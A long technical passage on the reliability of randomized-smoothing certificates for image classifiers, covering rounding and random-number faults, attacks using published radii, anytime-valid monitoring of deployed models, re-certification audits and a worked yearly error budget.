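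To account for rounding error, Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the lower limit of the radius is safe. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not fully solve the problem, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Interval arithmetic reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero, but they did not test it on randomized smoothing, where it would also have to cover the addition of the noise.

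### Compromised random numbers

Programs usually get their noise from a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a sequence of numbers that only looks random. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with a generator that had been tampered with and compared the radii with those from an untampered one. They used σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies of each image and alpha = 0.001. The table shows their most extreme setting and the two hardest to detect.

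| Setting | Largest overstatement of a radius | Images with more than double the radius | Bit streams that passed the frequency test | Normality test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme | 81 times | 18% | 0 of 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Hard to detect, first | 18 times | 5% | 299 of 1,000 | 0.000002 |
| Hard to detect, second | 6 times | 4% | 309 of 1,000 | 0.045 |

No radius can exceed 0.80 with these settings, so an 81-fold increase is only a small absolute change, from an honest radius of at most 0.01. An overstated radius may still be true, because the honest radius is only a lower limit. But Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius.

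The tests suggested by NIST, the US standards institute, can detect the attack in long streams, although the abstract says they fail to. With streams of a million bits, three of NIST's fifteen tests detected every setting, including the frequency test in the table, which a good generator should pass at least 980 times in 1,000. For the two settings that were hardest to detect, the pass rates dropped noticeably only above 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is only 100 bits. A separate test, which checks whether 5,000 noise values follow a normal distribution, missed the last setting at NIST's usual threshold of 0.01. A deployer who tests long streams would have caught all of these attacks, but the full suite takes hours, so nobody can run it continuously on a live service.

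Using more noisy copies doesn't help against a bad random number generator, because the Clopper-Pearson bound then accurately bounds the vote share under the wrong noise. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues add that a secure generator isn't enough, because the software still has to turn uniform random numbers into Gaussian ones, and an attacker can interfere with that step too.

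### Reusing honest noise

Even with a perfect random number generator, a service can lose its limit on total false certificates if it draws the noise once and reuses it for every query. Voráček and Hein point out that each certificate remains valid on its own, but the failures are no longer independent, as with pixels that share noisy copies. If a service certifies ten million slightly different versions of one borderline photograph, it might issue no false certificates 999 times out of 1,000 and ten million false certificates the remaining time. The average is still 10,000, but the ceiling of about 10,310 no longer applies.

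A smaller alpha still helps as long as the images are fixed before the service draws the noise, because the union bound holds under any dependence between the certification errors.

Even this protection fails if the noise is reused and an attacker can see earlier answers. The attacker can change the image a little at a time and keep each change that raises the reported radius. Some of these changes raise the true top-class probability, but others raise only the estimate from these particular noise samples. Fresh noise at each query would erase the second kind of gain, but reused noise lets it accumulate, and the attacker may reach an image for which that noise is certain to give a false certificate.

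A service could in principle choose an alpha small enough to cover every possible image. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images, so alpha would have to be about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰. 100,000 copies are enough for this, although the largest possible radius falls from 3.8σ to 1.0σ. For ImageNet photographs, a service would need more than 1.2 million copies, all classified the same way, to certify any radius. Drawing fresh noise takes much less computation.

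### A true certificate for a wrong answer

If an attacker alters the dog photograph so much that the base classifier labels 80% of its noisy copies "wolf", CERTIFY will return "wolf" with a radius of 0.41, and that certificate will be true. Cullen and colleagues conclude in their 2025 position paper that a certificate doesn't show whether somebody has already attacked the input. Their example is a useless classifier that certifies every image because it gives 75% of the votes to the same class whatever the input.

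A large radius does not show that an image is genuine either. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for smooth changes to images that were large in Euclidean distance but hard to see, and that produced a wrong label with a large radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals. On ImageNet with the same σ, the altered images had the smaller average radius, 0.38 compared with 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that each certificate is "still technically correct".

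The reply to this criticism is that nobody promised protection beyond the certified radius. If the smoothed classifier labels the original photograph correctly and its certificate is true, no change within that radius can make the label wrong. Cullen and colleagues concede this.

A true certificate of radius 0.41 for the image that arrives also covers the original image if the two are less than 0.41 apart. The smoothed classifier then gives both the same label. An attacker limited to changes smaller than 0.41 therefore cannot have caused a wrong answer on that image, although the classifier may already have been wrong on the original. Without such a limit, the certificate guarantees nothing about the original, and the service cannot measure how far an attacker moved the image because it has never seen the original.

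In response to the view that partial protection is better than none, Cullen and colleagues also argue that the word "guarantee" can lead users to neglect other defences, which they call security theatre. They offer no measurements of whether users behave this way. The concern matters most for services that let certified inputs skip other checks, since an attacker then has a reason to look for certified wrong answers.

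### What published radii tell an attacker

An attacker can also use a certified radius to rule out changes that are too small to work. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this to search for the smallest change that alters a smoothed classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, the typical change it found was about 12% smaller than with the next best method, and on ImageNet it was about half the size. The ImageNet figure overstates the method's advantage, because the sizes count only successful attacks, and the method succeeded on only 52% to 63% of images, compared with 82% to 91% for its main rival. Every change was larger than the certified radius, so no certificate was false.

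They advise services to release only the predicted class. Hiding the radius but publishing the vote shares would not work, since anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them. This advice is hard to follow for a service that sells certificates. It also offers little protection against an attacker who can run CERTIFY on their own copy of the model, and these experiments assumed extensive access to the model. As a compromise, the position paper suggests giving certificates only to people who already have trusted access.

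### Changes that the distance does not measure

A Euclidean radius of 0.41 covers a large change to a few colour values but only a tiny change to all of them at once. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. Brightening each by one level out of 255 moves the photograph a distance of 1.52, nearly four times the radius, although nobody could see the difference. In general, for an image with d colour values, a radius R covers a uniform change of at most R/√d per value. Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can also move it far outside the radius. The certificate does not cover such changes, whatever alpha is. Protecting against them requires a certificate for a different distance measure.

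### Model updates and stored certificates

A certificate applies to one smoothed classifier, with a particular network, noise level and input preprocessing. Once the service updates the network, the stored certificates apply only to the old model. Some may still hold for the new model, but alpha no longer gives any bound on how many.

A change of hardware or software can have the same effect. Floating-point sums depend on precision and order. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations across different machines, lists the order of additions, the merging of operations and scheduling as causes of varying results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave normally in one environment and misclassify in another, and these misled every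 verifier they tested. Those verifiers analyse the network mathematically, whereas randomized smoothing counts the answers of the running network, so it avoids this problem if certification and live predictions use the same environment. A service that certifies on one type of processor and predicts on another may be certifying a different classifier from the one it uses.

The network must also stay the same during a single certification run. Voráček and Hein note that the theorem requires each answer to be independent of earlier inputs and outputs, which rules out, for example, a classifier that changes its answer after a million calls. A service also violates this condition if it switches models halfway through the 100,000 copies or if its model learns from its queries.

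The safest policy is to store the model version and the environment with each certificate and to certify again after either changes. If the old model is still available, the service can use less computation by running both models on the same fresh noisy copies of an input and counting how often they disagree. If they agree on all 1,000 copies of the dog photograph, then with an error probability of 0.001 they disagree on at most 0.7% of all possible copies. Subtracting this from the old L of 0.796 gives 0.789, which reduces the radius from 0.41 to 0.40. A new certificate from 1,000 copies would have a radius of about 0.35. The transferred certificate has a total error probability of 0.002, because both the old bound and the comparison can fail, and each further update adds another 0.001.

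## Monitoring a live stream of queries

Recertifying after every update works only if the service knows about the update. Software libraries change, providers replace hardware, random number generators break, and users start sending different photographs, all without notice. To catch such changes, a service can run a confidence sequence over its queries, much as it does over the noisy copies of a single photograph.

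The same mathematics applies to a stream of queries, but its assumptions are harder to meet. When the service certifies one photograph, it draws all the noise itself, and p_A is the same for every copy. In a stream, users choose the inputs, and the failure rate can change at any time. The error probability for one query limits the chance of a false certificate, but for a stream it limits the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm. Limiting false alarms does not limit how many certificates are false.

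### Tracking the failure rate so far

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed the original monitor of this kind. Before launch, the service measures the model's error rate on a labelled sample and computes an upper bound on the true rate. After launch, whenever it learns whether an answer was right, it updates a lower bound on the running failure rate

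(r₁ + r₂ + ... + r_t) / t

where r_i is the probability that answer i is wrong. It raises an alarm once this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from before launch by more than a chosen tolerance. A false alarm requires one of the two bounds to be wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of that, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the service checks after every query for years.

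The test includes a tolerance because many changes in the data are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on images with motion blur, zigzag lines or shifted digits. Only the shifted digits consistently raised its error rate enough for an alarm. In one simulation, the upper bound calculated from 1,000 labelled points was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm required a lower bound about 7.5 points above the measured rate.

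The betting sequence that Voráček used for p_A assumes that every observation has the same mean. To monitor a changing failure rate, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound by Howard and colleagues that allows each query to have its own failure probability. Their theory still assumes that the queries are independent. The open-source library MAPIE implements their monitor.

The bound applies to the average failure rate so far, not to the next query. If a service answers a million queries with a failure rate of 1%, and the rate then jumps to 11%, the running average reaches 6% only after another million queries, of which 110,000 fail. No statistical method can detect the crossing sooner, because the average is below 6% until then.

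To react faster, a service can start a new test at every query and raise an alarm when any test crosses its threshold, but this makes the guarantee much weaker. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the guarantee is only that the first false alarm comes after an average of at least 20 queries. Raising that average to ten million requires an error probability of one in ten million for each test, which takes about five times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the delay before such an alarm is shorter when the change raises the failure rate more.

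A monitor can also test whether the failure rate has ever exceeded a limit, which is the aim of Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. They use betting, and a standard bet, which *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses to audit data labels, multiplies the wealth after each observation by

1 + λ(Z − m)

Here m is the limit, Z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a stake chosen beforehand. With m at 1% and λ at 10, a failure multiplies the wealth by 10.9 and a success multiplies it by 0.9. A thousand successes in a row reduce the wealth from 1 to about 10⁻⁴⁶, and it then takes about 44 failures to get back to 1. A monitor that is meant to run for years therefore has to divide its initial wealth among bets that start at many different times.

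### A calibration monitor and its rivals

If a model is calibrated, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes PITMonitor, which monitors a model for changes in calibration. For each prediction, it records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution, so an outcome at the 90th percentile gives 0.9. It then ranks each new value among all earlier ones. If nothing changes, every rank is equally likely. PITMonitor bets that new ranks will cluster where recent ones did, and gives a share 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of its money to the bet that starts at observation τ.

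Farran compared it with seven common detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. These are the false-alarm rates and average delays, in observations, for four of the eight:

| Detector | False alarms | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that starts locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
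| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 172 | 656 |

PITMonitor's false alarm rate stayed below its 5% limit, and it caught the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN did the same with fewer false alarms and much shorter delays. PITMonitor's advantage is that its guarantee holds for a stream of any length, while ADWIN's covers only one window of data at a time. The test used only 2,500 queries, so it does not show how often ADWIN would raise a false alarm over ten million.

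The theorem requires the recorded values to be independent and identically distributed as long as nothing changes. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and it becomes less sensitive after a long period without change. A bet that starts after a million observations has to grow by a factor of 2 × 10¹³ to raise an alarm by itself, compared with a factor of 40 for a bet that starts at the first observation.

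### Has the traffic changed, or the model?

If a certification service starts to abstain more often, users may be sending harder photographs or the network may have changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates two similar explanations for mortgages. When interest rates fall, more borrowers repay early, so a model can predict too few early repayments while still ranking borrowers correctly. Given the number of early repayments in a month, the probability that a particular set of borrowers repaid early depends only on how strongly the model's scores relate to early repayment. Xu's slope monitors use this conditional probability, and a separate monitor tracks the overall level.

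On monthly samples of 20,000 loans from 2016 to 2025, the level monitor first raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. A second monitor starts a new confidence sequence every month and checks whether these sequences disagree. It detected a weaker relation between scores and repayment for the frozen model in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a stronger one for the retrained model in August 2019. The theoretical guarantee for this monitor is an average of only 20 months before a false alarm. In simulations with a constant relation, at most 4.1% of runs had a false alarm within the 116 months. In earlier data, one alarm coincided with the model's annual retraining, so the method can also detect a model update.

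Many companies have a language model judge their product's answers, and a falling score can mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that also have human scores. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected a silent version change in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt also disturbed the main monitor, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On streams where nothing changed, the usual practice of repeating a 5% test on a rolling window raised false alarms 75% of the time.

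A certification service could monitor its system with a few fixed photographs. It would measure their vote shares very precisely at launch, then regularly run fresh noisy copies of them through the network. Users can't influence these shares, so a change must come from the network, the noise or the software. If one photograph's share fell from 80% to 78%, a betting test with a 5% false-alarm probability would need about 6,000 copies to detect the drop.

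In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) also test a guarantee's premises instead of its results, for safety proofs that rely on a mathematical model of the environment. In their example, a robot's move to the right has a 65% to 85% chance of success under the model, but wind raises the real figure to 95%. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure cannot make money on average if the model is right. With the wind, the wealth grows by about 4.5% per move and reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. Their monitor can reject the model, but an absence of alarms does not prove the model correct.

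### Labels that are scarce, late or missing

Most of these monitors need to know whether an answer was right. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by using another model to predict the missing ones. The method uses a small set of true labels to estimate and subtract the bias in these predictions, so bad predictions make the monitor slower but do not invalidate it.

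The new monitor raised alarms slightly earlier than Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. On images with increasing noise, with one true label and 15 guessed labels per step, the running error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the older method at 800. For a language model answering questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about 500 and 530, respectively. By default, these experiments allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would make the delays longer.

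Labels can also arrive too late to help. In card fraud, they arrive days or weeks after the transaction, when customers complain. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated delays of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 transactions. Indirect signals, such as changes in the inputs, revealed every simulated drift that altered the inputs but none that changed only the relation between the inputs and fraud.

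Delayed outcomes can also invalidate a betting test. If a forecaster predicts inflation a year ahead every month, twelve predictions are always awaiting outcomes, and one surprise can affect all of them. Each bet may be fair when the forecaster places it, but the product of all the bets can still have an expected value above 1. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two fixes, a modified stopping rule and redefined e-values, and warns of a severe loss of statistical power.

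A live stream never provides labels showing which certificates are false. Users can report a wrong answer, but they can't report how the smoothed classifier would label nearby photographs that nobody has sent.

Ordinary logs can directly show that a certificate is false. If the service certified one photograph as "dog" with a radius of 0.41 and another, only 0.3 away, as "wolf", at least one certificate is false. This check requires no extra runs of the network, but honest users rarely send photographs that close together, so it is more useful against somebody who submits many slightly altered versions of the same image.

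### Certifying old certificates again

A service can look for bad certificates by rechecking a random sample with more noisy copies. Suppose it has issued five million certificates for ten million queries, each based on 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph. An auditor draws 10,000 certificates at random, loads the stored model version, and runs a million fresh noisy copies of each photograph. From these votes, the auditor computes an upper bound on p_A with an error probability of one in a million. If this bound is below the L used for the original certificate, the auditor concludes that L was too high, although the certificate itself may still be true. The chance of reaching even one such conclusion by mistake across the whole audit is at most 1%.

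If the audit finds no contradictions, the fixed-sample 95% upper bound on the share of certificates with a detectable contradiction is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.03%, which is about 1,500 of the five million. The general ceiling of about 10,310 false certificates is about seven times as high, but it covers errors of every size.

The 0.03% requires a sample size fixed in advance. An anytime-valid bound is wider, by an amount that depends on how the auditor bets. The table gives 95% upper bounds per 10,000 certificates, from the count after 10,000 checks:

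| Contradictions found | Fixed sample | Uniform average over possible rates | Krichevsky-Trofimov betting | Half on "no contradictions", half on betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

The uniform average quadruples the bound for a clean audit because it places most of the wealth on rates far above zero. An auditor could instead bet everything on finding no contradictions. After n clean results, the wealth against a rate p is then (1 − p)⁻ⁿ, which gives exactly the fixed-sample bound of 3.0. But the first contradiction reduces the wealth to zero, and the bound can never improve again. Splitting the initial wealth equally between the two bets raises the bound for a clean audit only to 3.7 and leaves some wealth to bet with after a contradiction.

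Random draws from a finished log all have the same contradiction rate, whatever an attacker did while the service was running. If the auditor instead checks some of each day's certificates, the rate can change from one check to the next. If the checks find no contradictions, the bound of 3.0 still holds for their average rate, because the probability of n clean results is the product of the factors (1 − p_i), which is at most e raised to minus the sum of the p_i.

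Some of the repeated runs may come back late, for instance because a photograph needs an old type of processor. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) derives confidence sequences for delayed audits from the returned results and the number still pending. Counting every pending run as a contradiction is simpler and also safe. With 9,990 clean results and ten pending, the fixed-sample bound is then 17 per 10,000 instead of 3.

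### Why narrow misses escape

When CERTIFY uses 100,000 copies and overestimates a p_A of exactly 80%, L is typically only about 0.00035 too high. An audit with a million fresh copies would detect this error about once in 20,000 attempts. It would need about 30 million copies to detect the error half the time.

With a million copies, the audit reliably detects the error once L is too high by about 0.003, which makes the radius about 1% too large. Chance alone produces an error of that size in about one run in 20 million, so a contradiction almost certainly means that a premise has failed, for instance because the noise was faulty or the service stored the wrong model version. The audit is still worth doing because alpha does not cover such failures, even though the audit misses the ones it does cover.

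To find errors in the original run, the auditor has to change whatever might have caused them. A compromised random number generator could distort the audit in the same way as the original run, so the audit needs a different generator and preferably different software. Running the current network instead of the stored one serves a different purpose, which is to check whether old certificates still have enough support after an update.

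For a service that uses only 1,000 copies per certificate, the original errors are larger, and the same audit would catch about 60% of the overestimates of a p_A near 80%. But the audit would take as many runs of the network as certifying all ten million queries did, which is 143 days on one processor at the speed Lin and colleagues measured.

An audit that finds no contradictions can also miss a group with a high contradiction rate. If 1% of the certificates come from one camera model, a random draw of 10,000 includes only about 100 of them, and finding no contradictions among those 100 gives an upper bound of 3% on that camera model's contradiction rate. Li found that a single pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did.

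Running a separate monitor for each group requires a correction for the number of monitors, and averaging their wealth provides one. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that an average of e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if the e-values depend on each other. With 100 groups and a threshold of 20, one group can trigger the alarm alone if its wealth reaches 2,000, the same level a Bonferroni correction would require. Unlike with Bonferroni, several groups with moderate evidence can also trigger it together.

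### When the auditor chooses the cases

Auditors usually prefer to follow suspicions. If two contradictions involve night-time photographs, it makes sense to check more night-time photographs next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) works out what such an audit can prove. It defines a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a chosen share of all cases, such as 5%, and on which the system performs below a required level. The auditor may choose the next group after seeing all earlier results, but must draw the case at random from that group.

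The limit on false accusations still holds. If the system meets the required level in every group, each bet is fair whichever group the auditor picks, so the wealth reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. For certificates, the claim could be that at most 0.1% of those in any group of that size have a detectable contradiction. An auditor who bets on a rate of 5% multiplies the wealth by 50 for each contradiction and by 0.951 for each clean result. The auditor can then reject the claim after finding one contradiction in the first 19 checks or two in the first 98.

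A pass means much less because the checks no longer represent the whole set of certificates. It bounds only the average rate in the groups that the auditor visited. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second claim, that this auditor will eventually find a failure mode. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor's search budget runs out. Rejecting the claim shows that the system passed this audit. It shows that the system has no failure modes only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find one whenever one exists, and even then only in the limit of a large budget.

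The experiments show that a pass can be misleading. In the first, a simulated system had a deliberate weakness in advanced chemistry questions. An auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 questions, while auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed the system. In the second, a language model extracted social information from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were.

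### Alarms that never stopped

The strongest evidence against relying on these monitors comes from *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026), which studied three pretrained forecasting models on five real data streams, including electricity, traffic and weather. A small adaptive filter corrected each model's forecasts as the outcomes arrived. A monitor ranked the filter's latest error among the previous 250 and bet that the errors were changing. When the monitor's wealth reached 20, it signaled a drift, made the filter adapt faster, partly reset the filter, and restarted with a wealth of 1.

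The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. If they were, at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have produced an alarm. All 135 did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each, even though nobody had corrupted the data.

To find the cause, Han and Qu fed the same monitor artificial exchangeable errors. At most 1 run in 60 produced an alarm, so the betting code was not the cause. When they ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs produced alarms, the first of them within 67 steps. The system itself was making the errors dependent. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive outcomes shared 95 of their 96 values. The monitor also kept altering the filter whose errors it was tracking. The experiment does not show which of these contributed more to the dependence.

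The artificial data are better evidence than the 135 real runs, which come from only five streams. Real weather and traffic do change, so many of the alarms in those runs may have been correct in the narrow sense that the errors weren't exchangeable. Even so, an operator who gets hundreds of alarms learns little from any of them.

The automatic response to alarms caused the damage. During one difficult episode in the weather data, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the filter never had time to settle. With one forecasting model, the peak error was 12 times as high as without the monitor, and the total error by the end was 7 to 9 times as high. With the other two models, the filter broke down completely in all six runs. The partial reset alone was enough to cause this. When outcomes arrived 96 steps late, no run broke down, but the final error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times as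 high as without the monitor.

Replacing the detector didn't help. Two alternatives designed to detect changes raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with thresholds of 100,000. One useful part of the system was a rule that limits the influence of extreme errors, which reduced the harm from isolated bad labels by more than 90% on two of the streams. A fixed cutoff without any betting gave even better protection.

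Han and Qu advise anyone who reports an anytime-valid guarantee to also publish the number of alarms on clean data. They recommend testing the deployed program over its full running time on data that satisfy the guarantee's premise, checking the scores for dependence, and evaluating the alarm separately from the automatic response it triggers. Such tests need many runs, because even sixty runs without an alarm give a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the false-alarm probability, barely enough to support a claim of 5%.

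A monitor that ranks the radii or vote shares of live queries can fail in the same way. Users upload photographs in bursts, and night-time traffic differs from daytime traffic, so these values aren't exchangeable even when the service works perfectly. The re-certification audit is much safer because the auditor supplies the randomness by sampling the certificates and drawing the noise. The test on fixed photographs is also much safer, as long as each check uses fresh noise.

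Frequent false alarms can also lead engineers to ignore or disable the alerts, as *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes. The paper tested five common drift detectors over simulated 30-day periods. The population stability index, a popular measure, often raised false alarms when it had fewer than about 200 samples.

Han and Qu conclude that monitoring lacks a response that does limited harm when the alarm is wrong. A certification service could let an alarm from live traffic trigger only a re-certification audit, and withdraw certificates only if the audit finds contradictions. Users would keep their certificates during the audit. After a false alarm, auditing 10,000 certificates would take at most 143 processor-days, and a smaller audit would take less.

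## A worked error budget for one service

This example uses a hypothetical service that receives ten million photographs a day, or 3.65 billion a year. It runs CERTIFY on each one with σ = 0.5, fresh Gaussian noise and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Half the runs end in a certificate. The service also answers ten million PREDICT requests a day, mostly for altered copies of photographs it has already certified. Its operator wants to publish a claim about a whole year and has to decide how much error to allow, and where.

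### Three ways to divide alpha

The per-query budget sets alpha to the usual 0.001 for every photograph, which allows an average of up to 3.65 million false certificates a year.

The budget allows a 1% chance of any false certificate during the year. Dividing that equally among 3.65 billion runs gives each an alpha of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². This is a Bonferroni correction. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) notes that it works only if the maximum number of tests is known in advance.

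The unlimited budget allows a 1% chance of any false certificate for as long as the service exists. It needs an endless list of alphas that adds up to 1%, an approach known as alpha-spending. In *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019), the levels fall with a power of the query's position i in the stream. If the power is 2, query i gets

α_i = 6 × 0.01 / (π² i²)

because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6. The last query of the first year gets an alpha of about 4.6 × 10⁻²². The guarantee follows from the union bound, so it holds however the tests depend on each other, as *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) points out.

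The table gives the certified radius, in multiples of σ, for a photograph on which all the noisy copies agree and for one on which 80% agree. The unlimited-budget figures are for the last query of the first year.

| Budget | All agree, 100,000 copies | 80% agree, 100,000 copies | All agree, 1,000 copies | 80% agree, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query | 3.81 | 0.83 | 2.46 | 0.70 |
| Yearly | 3.46 | 0.81 | 1.94 | 0.53 |
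| Unlimited | 3.30 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.42 |

With 100,000 copies, moving from the per-query to the yearly budget shrinks the radius by 9% for the unanimous photograph and 2% for the other. It also lowers the upper bound on the expected number of false certificates from 3.65 million a year to 0.01. An operator who can run 100,000 copies has little reason to keep the per-query budget.

Few operators can afford 100,000 copies per photograph, which would take about 14,300 processors. With 1,000 copies, the service needs only 143 processors, but the yearly budget then reduces the radius by 21% to 24% and the unlimited budget reduces it by 32% to 40%. Drawing about 3,850 copies would restore the unanimous photograph's radius of 2.46σ under the yearly budget and take about 550 processors.

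### Photographs near the threshold

If the service certifies only one fixed radius, a stricter budget turns some certificates into abstentions. A radius of 0.5 requires a top-class probability p_A above 84.13%. This table shows how high p_A must be for an even chance of a certificate:

| Budget | 100,000 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Per-query | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Yearly | 84.9% | 91.6% |
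| Unlimited | 85.2% | 94.1% |

With 100,000 copies, the choice of budget matters only for photographs in a narrow band of p_A values. A photograph with a p_A of 85% gets a certificate almost every time under the per-query budget, about three times in four under the yearly budget, and about once in 50 under the unlimited one. Photographs with a p_A above 86% nearly always get a certificate under all three budgets. With 1,000 copies, the band is several percentage points wide, and the operator should measure how much real traffic falls inside it before choosing a budget.

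Stable photographs need few copies under any budget. If every copy gets the same label, 40 copies are enough for the per-query budget, 155 for the yearly budget and 285 for the unlimited budget.

### A better schedule for an unlimited stream

The 1/i² schedule allocates the error budget poorly, because 99.94% of the total error probability goes to the first 1,000 queries, which arrive in under nine seconds. The largest possible radius falls from 3.89σ for the first query to 3.37σ by the end of the first day, and then only to 3.30σ by the end of the year.

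Allocating the error budget by year is better. The service allots 6 × 0.01/(π² y²) to year y and divides it equally among that year's runs. The largest radius is 3.46σ in the first year, the same to two decimals as under the yearly budget, and 3.42σ in the tenth. The operator has to commit to a maximum number of runs for each year but not to a closing date.

*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes a danger of alpha-spending called alpha-death, in which the significance levels shrink towards zero until almost no later test can succeed. This is a serious problem for a researcher with a fixed amount of data per hypothesis, but it hardly matters here. The service can draw more noisy copies of an input whenever it needs stronger evidence, and the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

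For the same reason, more sophisticated spending rules barely increase the radius. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) proves that a refined version of alpha-spending is never worse than the plain one. For a service with one fixed radius, the refined version advances the schedule only when a query is refused. If half of the queries get certificates, the 1/i² schedule gives the last query of the year four times as much alpha, which increases the largest radius that query could support by about 0.2%.

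Setting the maximum number of runs takes more care than setting the schedule, because every retry after an abstention and every recertification after a model update counts as a new run. The maximum can be generous, though, since allowing for 36.5 billion runs instead of 3.65 billion lowers the largest radius under the yearly budget only from 3.46σ to 3.44σ.

### Prediction and abstention

The yearly budget so far covers only certificates, but PREDICT can also return the wrong class. The operator therefore splits the 1% equally between the two procedures, giving each run an alpha of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². The largest certified radius stays at 3.46σ.

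The new alpha affects predictions more than certificates because predictions use fewer copies. With 100 copies and two classes, PREDICT at an alpha of 0.001 answers once the leading class has 67 votes. At the new alpha it needs 85, so it would abstain about 87% of the time on the unaltered dog photograph, where 80% of the copies are labelled "dog". With 1,000 copies it would answer reliably only for shifts up to 0.22, down from 0.30, and with 10,000 copies up to 0.35, down from 0.38. The certified radius for that photograph is about 0.41 in all these cases, so an operator who budgets only for certificates would miss this loss.

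Abstentions don't count as errors, so they get no share of the 1%. They need their own allowance, stated as a number of queries. With 1,000 copies per image and an alpha of 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 4% of ImageNet images. At that rate, this service would abstain on 400,000 predictions a day. The service's stricter alpha will raise that figure, and an attacker can raise it much further.

### Audits

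If the auditor rechecks 10,000 random certificates at the end of the year and finds no contradictions, the 95% upper bound on the contradiction rate is 0.03%, or about 550,000 of the year's 1.83 billion certificates. The budget includes the audit only to check for failed premises.

If every certificate issued during a fault would show a contradiction when rechecked, this audit of 10,000 certificates has a 95% chance of detecting a fault that lasts about 2.6 hours. It would miss a one-hour fault about a third of the time, and such a fault would produce more than 200,000 bad certificates.

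A clean audit also describes only past behavior, so an audit in June doesn't cover a library update in July. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on certifying changes that AI systems propose to formal specifications, argues more generally that two systems can behave identically until certification and differently afterwards. Past results therefore support a claim about the future only with the further assumption that conditions persist.

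### Why common-cause failure has no alpha

The service's noise has a known distribution, but no known distribution describes how often a random number generator breaks or somebody loads the wrong model file.

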